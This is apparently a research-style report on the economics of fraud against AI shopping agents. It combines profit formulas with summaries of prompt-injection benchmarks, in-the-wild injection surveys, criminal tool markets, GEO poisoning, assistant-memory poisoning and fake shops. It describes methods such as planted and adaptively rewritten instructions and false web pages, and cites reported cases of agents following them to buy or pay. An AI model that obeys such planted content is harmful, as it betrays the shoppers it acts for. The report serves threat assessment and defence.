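The cost per visit can also make a route unprofitable. One cent might be realistic for a page that agents find through ordinary search, but if the attacker paid $2 a click to attract them, each success would have to bring in more than $222. For advertising fraud, v is only about 1.3 cents at Methbot's price of $13 per thousand views. Even if every visit counted as a success, the average visit would bring in 0.6 cents, less than the assumed cost of one cent. This kind of fraud needs very cheap visits, so fraudsters are more likely to disguise simple bots as agents than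 to manipulate real agents.

N is hard to estimate. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises data from HUMAN, which found that agent traffic grew rapidly in 2025 but remained a tiny share of all traffic. Visit counts also overstate the number of shoppers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites an estimate from website operators that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. An attacker who sees 169 visits may therefore have reached only a handful of people, each of whom will buy at most one vacuum.

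### Why many feasible attacks never happen

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or an important date as a password, but thieves empty a much smaller share of bank accounts.

Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley argued that this is true when an attacker wants to get at one particular person. An attacker who goes after everybody has to pay for all the failures as well. They expressed the expected profit as:

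(1 − P) × (sum of pᵢ × Gᵢ over all users) − C(N)

P is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud. For each user i, pᵢ is the chance that the attack works and Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain. C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. The formula for agents is a simpler version that uses averages. It replaces pᵢ with s, Gᵢ with v, 1 − P with q × (1 − k), and C(N) with cN + F.

Florêncio and Herley supposed that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one person in a million, so if each account contains $100, it is worth a hundredth of a cent per person targeted. If 100 criminals try this, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money, so each gets a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

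Criminals may also ignore a workable attack because they have a better one. Researchers found a way to use stolen European bank cards without the PIN, but American cards worked in Europe without a PIN, so thieves had little reason to use the technique.

The argument is persuasive, but the password percentages are invented, and anyone can easily declare an attack unprofitable after it has failed to appear. An attack's profitability can also change. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as just one "possible strategy" for making money from infected computers. Ransomware became a major criminal trade once cryptocurrency gave attackers a convenient way to collect payments that banks couldn't reverse.

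### One planted page and many copies of an agent

Florêncio and Herley described how people with bad passwords can still be fairly safe as long as the passwords are bad in different ways. Agents remove that protection because copies of the same agent are much more alike. By Forter's count, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT together place about 90% of agent orders. An attacker can open an account with one of them, see how it reacts to a page, and get a fair idea of how it will behave for other customers, while someone guessing passwords has to test each guess on other people's accounts.

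In the tests reported in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), one false news item that cost less than a cent to produce led an AI share-trading agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. Every other agent that read the same feed would place orders of similar value, at no extra cost to the attacker. But the paper estimates that an attacker who traded ahead of these orders would earn only about $10 per agent, or 0.06% of the orders' value, and would need capital and a brokerage account.

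Shopping agents are also less uniform than the market shares suggest. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and an agent looking for a rice cooker will never open a page about vacuums. The company behind an agent can correct every copy at once, so s could drop to almost zero overnight after an attacker has spent a month building up traffic.

Competition would also reduce each attacker's income. If several sellers plant text for the same search, only one can win each sale. With the inputs above, three equally successful attackers competing for $3 would average $1 each, less than the $1.11 each needs to break even. A method that anybody can copy may therefore stop being profitable soon after it becomes popular.

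Cheaper software doesn't solve these problems. netwars' *The Sutton effect* reports a study by Collier, Hughes and Thomas, which found that AI programming tools had so far made little difference to the business of cybercrime. For most of the routes in the table, getting the money out is likely to remain harder than manipulating the agent. A lawful seller has much less to worry about, because a customer who is happy with the vacuum won't ask for a refund.

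## How often agents can be manipulated in tests

A lawful seller can try to influence agents with methods that already work on people, such as a better position on the page, a badge or a more persuasive description. Some researchers have measured how strongly these methods affect an agent's choices. Others have planted false claims or instructions and counted how often agents acted on them.

### What ordinary sales methods are worth

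In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shopped there for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers made 500 versions of each page, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. They then calculated how much each advantage, such as a badge, would let a seller raise its price without losing sales.

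| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are the least certain because the researchers kept their price changes fairly small and probably never doubled a price. A dishonest seller can't give itself the shop's badge, but a few fake reviews could add 0.1 stars. On a $250 vacuum, that would be worth about $60 to $170 if the same percentages applied.

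Rewriting a description had a smaller and less reliable effect. A second AI model, instructed not to invent features, rewrote one product's text, and the agents shopped 200 times before and after the change. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one phone case's share rose by 23.6 points.

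These preferences can change without warning. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top, so a seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the benefit when the model was updated.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the monetary value of single sentences. They showed an agent two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They did this 113,472 times with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines.

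An agent running on GPT-4o would pay 12.9% more for headphones described as the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers, or about $17 more for a $130 pair. It would pay 19.8% more for headphones described as recommended by audio experts, but just 1.6% more for headphones marked "only a few left in stock". It would also pay 22.3% more for headphones described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers than for headphones described as returned by 1 out of 10, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

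For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth only 1.8%. Most of the models were old by late 2026, so the dollar amounts may not apply to current agents. The researchers treated every sentence as true, but a fraudster could write the same sentence about a product that nobody has bought.

### Fake awards and fast offers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions meant to manipulate the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the most aggressive instructions got a dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open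 models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

However, in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Across all the models tested, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). A business could exploit this by using a faster computer to reply first, even if it described its product honestly. For now, this has little effect on shopping agents that read ordinary store pages, where all the prices are on display.

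### Planted instructions in a test shop

*Who Pays the Price?* tested planted text in a working copy of an online shop. The attacker could write only reviews, ratings and product information, as a customer or seller can on a real marketplace. Two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each ran with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried each of 264 attacks three times on all four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs.

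Only 1,872 of these runs tested indirect prompt injection. In the rest, the attacker altered the user's own request, which an outside fraudster normally can't do. The indirect attacks succeeded in 54% of runs overall:

| Agent | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| BrowserUse | 53.0% | 53.9% |

In many of these attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, which is the "stealthy parasitism" mentioned earlier. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about 50% of runs, while the agent failed to do the user's task properly in only about 19%. So in at least 31% of runs, the attack worked and the user had no obvious reason to complain. A company that judged its agent only by completed tasks would count those runs as successes.

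Pictures worked as well as text. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, the researchers added a false promotion to the photograph of the least popular pack. Its share of the agent's choices rose from 10% to 77%, but only to 23% when the page also showed a poor rating for the pack.

The attacks in that shop were fixed in advance. In *AgentLAB*, a program revised the attacks in response to the agent's actions, across 644 test cases in 28 simulated settings. One type of attack gradually changes the agent's goal, as with the shopper whose agent ended up choosing a more expensive shirt. This type succeeded in 5.3% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.8% against Gemini 3 Flash, 73.7% against GPT-5.1 and 92.2% against the open model Qwen-3.

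Spreading an attack over several steps also made GPT-5.1 easier to manipulate into doing an extra task. A single planted message worked in 2.1% of cases, and a series of messages worked in 21.5%. Neither ever worked on Sonnet 4.5.

### True listings and false web pages

An agent that ignores planted instructions can still be misled by planted information. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) studies a seller who adds a short, true statement to its own listing that prompts the agent to look something up. The search leads to pages the seller has planted, which falsely make competing products seem unsafe. The listing breaks none of the usual marketplace rules, and neither the listing nor the pages contain instructions for the agent.

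The researchers had eight commercial models rank lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, job advertisements or rental homes, 250 times for each model and category. When the false information arrived as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the seller's item up in most categories. The GPT-5.4 and Grok models generally left it where it was or moved it down. The researchers supplied the search result themselves, so they didn't test whether a real search engine would find such pages.

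The experiment did test whether agents would search without prompting. The stronger model from each company searched more often than the weaker one, and models usually searched more when allowed to reason for longer. A capable model is probably more likely to notice an unfamiliar claim and check it before giving advice. Developers want this behaviour because a model's knowledge goes out of date and a product warning may be new. The experiment couldn't determine whether the behaviour came from safety training or from something earlier in the models' development.

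Recognising false information didn't always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the information fabricated and still promoted the item. Most models could identify the false information when asked directly, but they were poor at telling invented things from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. An agent that dismissed everything unfamiliar would therefore also dismiss genuine new warnings.

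Claude models were among the most resistant to planted instructions in the other experiments but among the most vulnerable in this one, so a low rate of successful injections is weak evidence that an agent is hard to manipulate.

### Browsing agents in 2026

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, is the best recent comparison. It took planted instructions from live websites and tested them on seven models in a closed copy of the web, with 1,024 tasks per model. When an attack failed, a program analyzed the agent's actions and rewrote the instructions, for up to 64 attempts.

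| Model | Original text | After rewriting, all goals | After rewriting, goals that need an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

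The last column covers attacks that had to make the agent take an action that changed something, such as a purchase. The remaining attacks only had to change the agent's answer, such as by making it give a false recommendation. These succeeded more often, in 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection on the agent safety tests of July 2026. In Anthropic's own browser software, none of the attacks in 129 test scenarios succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129, a standard approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence). In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the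 time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has an interest in showing low manipulation rates for Claude. Even if Claude could never be manipulated, that would protect few shoppers, because Muse, Grok and ChatGPT place about nine in ten agent orders.

Outside researchers who let the attacker adapt have found much higher rates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested misleading pop-ups on agents with added defences, and the pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time on average. On one agent, the SnapGuard defence held the fixed version of the attack to a 15.9% success rate, but the adapted version succeeded 80.6% of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that leading models still follow planted instructions when a group of AI agents works together to find instructions that succeed.

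### Why the rates differ so much

The age and size of the model explain part of the spread from 0% to 95%. GPT-4o and small open models did badly in almost every test, and each company's newer models have tended to do better. The software around the model also matters. In the test shop, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse.

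An attack also works better if it resembles what the user asked for. In *Who Pays the Price?*, attacks meant to make agents buy a particular product succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when the user wanted that kind of product, and in about 30% when the user wanted a different kind. Attacks with a goal other than a purchase succeeded in 28% of runs with NanoBrowser and 6% with BrowserUse. This favours a vacuum maker trying to outsell its competitors over a thief trying to make the agent open a bank account page.

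The number of attempts has a large effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be:

- after 10 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%
- after 100 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

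The measured success rate after a hundred attempts is far lower than it would be if every attempt had the same chance of working, so some targets evidently resist nearly everything while others fail after a few attempts. A fraudster can practise on an agent and keep the text that works, but the shopper's agent may then read that text only once. The hundred-attempt figure is the chance that practice produces at least one success, which can be much higher than the share of shoppers' agents that will obey the chosen text.

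Deployed products often have safeguards that tests of the model alone leave out. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that made 100 attempts in each test environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. Safeguards helped less for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

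Researchers also define success differently. In one part of *BrowseSafe++*, Sonnet 5 followed the planted text on at least 20% of pages, according to a judge model. Its rate for original text in the table above is 2.1%, but that test counted an attack as successful only if it achieved a goal the researchers had set in advance. The stricter definition probably accounts for much of the tenfold gap, although the two tests also used different samples of pages.

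An agent has to reach the planted text before it can follow it. One type of attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 71% of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97% of runs that started at the planted text. Most of the difference seems to come from agents that got lost on the way. More competent agents may therefore run into more attacks, even if they resist each one better.

### What range to use for s

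None of the experiments measured s, the attack success rate in the profit formula, for Muse, Grok or ChatGPT as customers use them, so a forecaster has to adjust the laboratory rates. A range of 0.5% to 30% seems reasonable for attacks that need a purchase. Where s falls in that range depends on how much work the attacker does.

| Attacker's method | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies planted instructions from other sites | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
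| Tests and rewrites instructions until the agent buys | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Improves a listing without planting instructions | 0% | 4% | 24% |

The first row is based on the results for original text in *BrowseSafe++*. The last row uses the sales gained by rewriting descriptions in the ACES shop, because a seller profits only from the choices that the new text changes.

The middle row takes more judgement. After rewriting, attacks that needed an action succeeded in 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. These two models resisted best, and the companies behind popular shopping agents can presumably afford models at least as good. If safeguards cut these rates by a factor of nearly six, as they did for Opus 4.5, attacks would succeed in 1.4% to 5% of tasks. The best guess is 5%, the top of that range, because other companies' safeguards may be weaker than Anthropic's. It isn't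 higher because text that worked once in 64 attempts may fail on the next shopper's agent.

Some targets fall outside the range. An agent built on a cheap or outdated model could have a rate of 60% to 90%. An attacker who only needs to change a recommendation could also exceed 30%, but many shoppers who see the changed recommendation won't buy the product. An order that the shopper rejects on the approval screen counts as a failed payment check (q) and shouldn't also reduce s.

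With the inputs used earlier for a $3 scam, a success rate (s) of 5% lowers the break-even point from 8,824 visits to about 2,600. If s is below 0.74%, the scam can't break even, however many visits it gets. Copied instructions succeeded against GPT-5.5 only 0.5% of the time, so a fraudster who relied on them would lose money on that model, but one who tested and rewrote them could make a profit.

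## Attacks and services already on the market

The companies that run shopping agents don't publish how often planted text fools the agents, so outsiders can't measure s, the attack success rate, for real customers. Researchers have instead searched the web for planted text and read advertisements from people who sell manipulation as a service. This is much better evidence of what people are attempting than of what works.

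### What a billion web addresses contained

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues counted planted instructions on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discuss prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding data from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

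| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve somebody's reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. The reputation row includes 1,040 instructions that promote content or a product, about 7% of all those found, from only 35 hosts. The researchers had no category for payments. In late 2025, people who planted instructions were mostly trying to interfere with AI systems or keep them away.

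Just 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the instructions. Much of this repetition was within single websites, so it may not mean that many groups share a toolkit. Of the ten wordings that appeared on the most pages, only two turned up on more than 15 hosts, and both only asked for meaningless output.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They gave each model the pages in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed in 81 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. Commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. Some models failed to obey only because the page was too long for them to process. The average is close to the best guess of 2% for an attacker who copies instructions from other sites, but most of these instructions didn't ask for a purchase, and none of the models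 could make one.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132. Most of the harmful examples looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published. One promotional instruction seemed to come from automated search-marketing software, which suggests that some marketers were already getting these instructions from a supplier.

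Both studies probably missed the more careful attackers. The archive leaves out most social media, and a dishonest site can show planted text to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Security companies have found a few pages with a clearer way to make money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to get itself approved as an advertisement by the AI software that advertising companies use to reject scams. Human shoppers who later saw the advertisement would be the ones to lose money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real review system.

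Other pages in the same study contained instructions for agents to subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation, buy running shoes for $45 or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 ranked the attacks by what the attacker seemed to want, because it had little information about which ones succeeded.

In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten examples that the security company Forcepoint had found on live websites. One was the same $5,000 request. Sewani considered it a weapon ready for immediate use, but it may be a joke, because the PayPal account is called "shiftypumpkin" and few payment checks would let an agent send $5,000 to a stranger. Another page asked for donations, one promoted its author's consulting work, and one told agents to send their users to its site. Most of the rest tried to disrupt or silence the AI system.

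Sewani concluded from similar wording on different sites that the attackers were using organised tools. This is weak evidence, because anyone can copy the wording from an article about prompt injection. Sewani also called the instruction to send users to a particular site one of the most widespread, but Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 instances of a very similar instruction, all on one host.

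The best documented attempt to take money from agents became public in July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the manual for a piece of programming software. An agent trying to fix a programmer's error could find the site through a search engine. The operator used text that human visitors couldn't see to tell the agent that it needed a $3 licence key and how to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displayed a worthless key. The operator also asked human visitors to pay, so didn't depend entirely on agents.

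Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the operator may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). In the profit formula, this trades a smaller v for a higher q, the share of successful attacks that pass the payment checks. But an operation charging $3 a time needs more than 333,000 payments to take $1 million.

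Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and pay, running it with 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, and no real money was at risk. It paid when running on four of the models, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama. That is 15% of the models rather than 15% of attempts, so it isn't an attack success rate. Zscaler had also told the agent to work independently, whereas Muse and ChatGPT Wallet ask the user to approve each purchase.

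The operator's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, so they may have come from an earlier scheme. The public record of cryptocurrency transfers wouldn't show any card payments.

Zscaler traced the page to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the account linked to ten similar websites. Some asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market reports. One was the site with the $45 running shoes that Unit 42 had described four months earlier, so the two companies had apparently found the same operator. Running ten linked sites with different pretexts takes organisation, although one person could do it.

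A separate site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. An agent that sees only the fake has little to compare it with, and this may often happen when an agent looks for an unfamiliar shop.

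Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler did not identify anyone whose agent had actually paid.

### Tools for sale on criminal forums

In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising software that plants instructions for AI agents in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, the figure used for the fixed cost F in the profit formula.

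The samples Proofpoint obtained were designed to steal information. One calendar invitation was meant to make an email assistant upload financial data to the attacker, and an advertisement contained instructions for agents to search the user's files for passwords. None of the samples was designed to influence a purchase. A buyer of the web page generator could presumably adapt it to do so, but would still have to find a way to collect the money.

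Some of the samples may not work. One PDF, for example, had its instruction in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use the tools regularly or on a large scale, and suggested that criminals had little reason to switch while deceiving people still worked well. Florêncio and Herley gave the same explanation for why thieves ignored a workable attack on European bank cards.

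The cookie-stuffing service Saucekit cost three times as much, but at least one of its customers is known to have made good money with it. Proofpoint doesn't report what any customer of the injection tools earned.

Criminals are also trying to hire people who understand AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found more of these job offers on forums after January 2026, including advertisements for prompt engineers from people who had previously recruited programmers and confidence tricksters. Other people offered voice bots for telephone fraud, or cheap access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Sophos did not check whether these products worked. Some forum members doubted that AI was much use to them, and others feared that it would take their jobs. The posts don't mention shopping agents, so they are evidence of general demand for AI skills, but not of a plan to use those skills against shoppers.

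Criminals also cheat one another. Some sellers charge $60 to $700 for ordinary language models that they advertise as special hacking AI, according to a December 2026 study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University. The researchers examined the leaked code of one such service and found that it ran on a freely available model from the French company Mistral, with an instruction to pretend that it had no restrictions, and drew its answers from public security articles. The advertised functions for scanning networks and writing viruses did not exist.

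More than 4,000 people had registered with this service, but only about 200 paid. If each of those 200 paid once, at a price in the range the researchers found, the seller took between $12,000 and $140,000 for a product that didn't do what the advertisement claimed. Someone selling fake injection tools could presumably do the same, so a posted price doesn't show that a tool can fool an agent.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

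GEO services are easier to examine because companies sell them openly. On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated one on its annual consumer-rights show, using an invented product called the Apollo-9 smart wristband. The wristband supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood sugar without breaking the skin (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*).

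The testers used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program they had bought on an ordinary Chinese shopping site, and uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles about the Apollo-9 wristband. China Media Project adds that they also produced and spread AI-written reviews by fictional customers and praise from fictional experts. Within hours, two popular AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about smart wearable devices. Three days later, more models were recommending it.

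The articles, like the imaginary vacuum maker's fake reviews, needed no instructions for the AI, so a defence that looks only for planted instructions would have missed them.

The test has some weaknesses. A broadcaster that wants a striking story has reason to show the answers that worked, and the published accounts omit how many questions the testers asked and how often the wristband appeared. There were also no genuine reviews to contradict the false ones. But the Apollo-9 had to compete with well-known brands when people asked about wearables in general, and its claims were absurd enough to make a careful shopper suspicious, so a seller who told smaller lies about a real product might do better.

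ByteDance said the GEO system had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its model, Qwen. Alibaba's reply does not address the main problem, which is that a model that reasons well can still recommend a bad product if its search returns a dozen false reviews.

China had no specific rules for GEO services in March 2026. Its market regulator had recently promised more work on digital advertising, including content written by AI. Song Xiangqing, vice-president of the Commerce Economy Association of China, called for an approved list of trusted sources and a law against deliberately polluting the sources that AI systems use.

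China Media Project notes that officials also use the term "AI poisoning" for foreign ideas they consider hostile. A list of trusted sources could protect shoppers from invented wristbands, but it could also help the government decide what chatbots may say about politics. New rules might therefore protect shoppers less than the consumer-rights show suggests.

### What a recommendation costs

Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com list three-month GEO packages for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), China Media Project reports. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* (Lv, Yicai) reports that one provider quoted 3,600 yuan for a single keyword and promised that the client's name would appear in several AI models' recommendations within seven working days. Yicai collected the quote in late 2025, so the trade predates the Apollo-9 test.

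Another provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed each a place in the top three on any AI platform. It can't keep that promise if four clients want the same keyword. The founder of one GEO company said businesses hope their competitors won't poison AI answers but do it themselves. If so, the effects of much of this spending may cancel out, and GEO companies would earn money whether or not their clients gained any sales.

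Lv also cites iiMedia Research, a Chinese firm that estimated worldwide spending on GEO at $11.3 billion in 2025 and forecast $29.2 billion for 2026. For China alone, it estimated 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and forecast 94.2 billion yuan ($13.6 billion) for 2026. These figures cover the whole industry, including companies that just help clients describe their products clearly, so they don't show how much of the spending goes to false content.

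Even as totals, these figures look high. At 3,600 yuan for three months, 34.9 billion yuan would buy 9.7 million packages in one year, and more than a million even at the highest listed price. Large brands may pay far more than the listed prices, but iiMedia was probably also counting other kinds of marketing. As with the early Methbot estimates, it is risky to treat a market researcher's total as money somebody received.

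### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Western companies have tried a different approach, which Microsoft (2026) calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot can keep notes about a user between conversations, so a single click could influence a recommendation weeks later.

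In 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links that people had received by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One sold security products. The most aggressive requests were meant to store a whole advertisement in the assistant's memory.

This differs from ordinary indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so an agent that distrusts everything it reads on web pages could still obey it. The technique resembles cookie stuffing, but a note in an assistant's memory might last much longer than a cookie, and the attacker earns nothing unless the note changes what the user buys.

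Nobody knows how often these attempts work. Microsoft counted them but did not say how many assistants stored the notes or later gave different advice. It reported that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft makes Copilot, so it has an interest in reporting that those behaviours stopped, but it also sells security software, which gives it a reason to make the threat sound serious.

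Companies can copy the technique with little skill because free code and website plug-ins create the buttons for them. Suppliers promote these tools as a way to get mentioned more often in AI answers. Thirty-one businesses with no apparent connection used much the same technique, which is better evidence of reuse than Microsoft's rivals in the security industry have found on criminal forums. Many of these businesses probably regard it as marketing. A company that asks an assistant to trust it hasn't necessarily lied about its products, but the visitor who clicked the button wanted only a summary.

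### Fake shops in AI answers

Fake shops are the clearest case of fraud that already reaches shoppers through AI. In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had given shoppers links to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. Some offered discounts of up to 80%.

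Russell & Bromley had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in January, and the retailer Next had absorbed it. The brand no longer had its own website, but people still wanted its bags. Anna Jones of Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the copies, thought somebody might have "poisoned" ChatGPT with misleading pages. A simpler explanation is that the copies were the best match for the name once the real site was gone, so the scammers may not have needed to manipulate the AI.

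*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a larger test that supports this. A company called Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Podqi counted a website as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold imitations.

| Chatbot | Answers that showed a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
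| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Across all three chatbots, 57% of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, while 9% warned the shopper away. If the 57% applied equally to each chatbot, ChatGPT would have recommended a risky site in about 4.6% of its answers. Small brands fared worst, and questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to produce risky answers. These questions are harder than most shopping requests, so the rates for everyday use may well be lower.

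Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives Podqi's result as more than 18% of answers, but that figure includes invalid web addresses, which can't take anyone's money. It also reports that Spokeo, a company that compiles personal data, found 65 fake sites copying 60 brands. Spokeo's co-founder told CBS News that AI had made it very easy to build a website, so a scammer who loses one fake site can soon replace it.

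Podqi tested answers to questions and did not let agents buy anything. A person who follows a bad link may still notice an odd address or an unlikely discount. If an agent completes the purchase, the user loses that chance unless they check the shop's name on the approval screen. However, some fake shops ask for a bank transfer instead of a card payment, and an agent that can pay only by card could not complete the order.

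### Where each payout route stands in December 2026

Placing these cases on the four milestones requires two starting dates. Fraud that needs only a recommendation could have begun by Black Friday 2025, when AI assistants were already sending many people to shops. Agents that complete purchases reached a mass audience with Muse in September 2026, though they still handle so little spending that "at scale" overstates their use.

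| Payout route | 1. Launch at scale | 2. Documented profit | 3. Organised operation or service for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful seller's product ranked higher | 2025 | Not shown | Late 2025 (GEO packages) |
| Fake shop | 2025 | Likely by June 2026, but no loss figure | Not shown |
| Counterfeit product | 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Payment the user never asked for | September 2026 | Not shown | March to July 2026 (ten linked sites) |
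| Affiliate commission | 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
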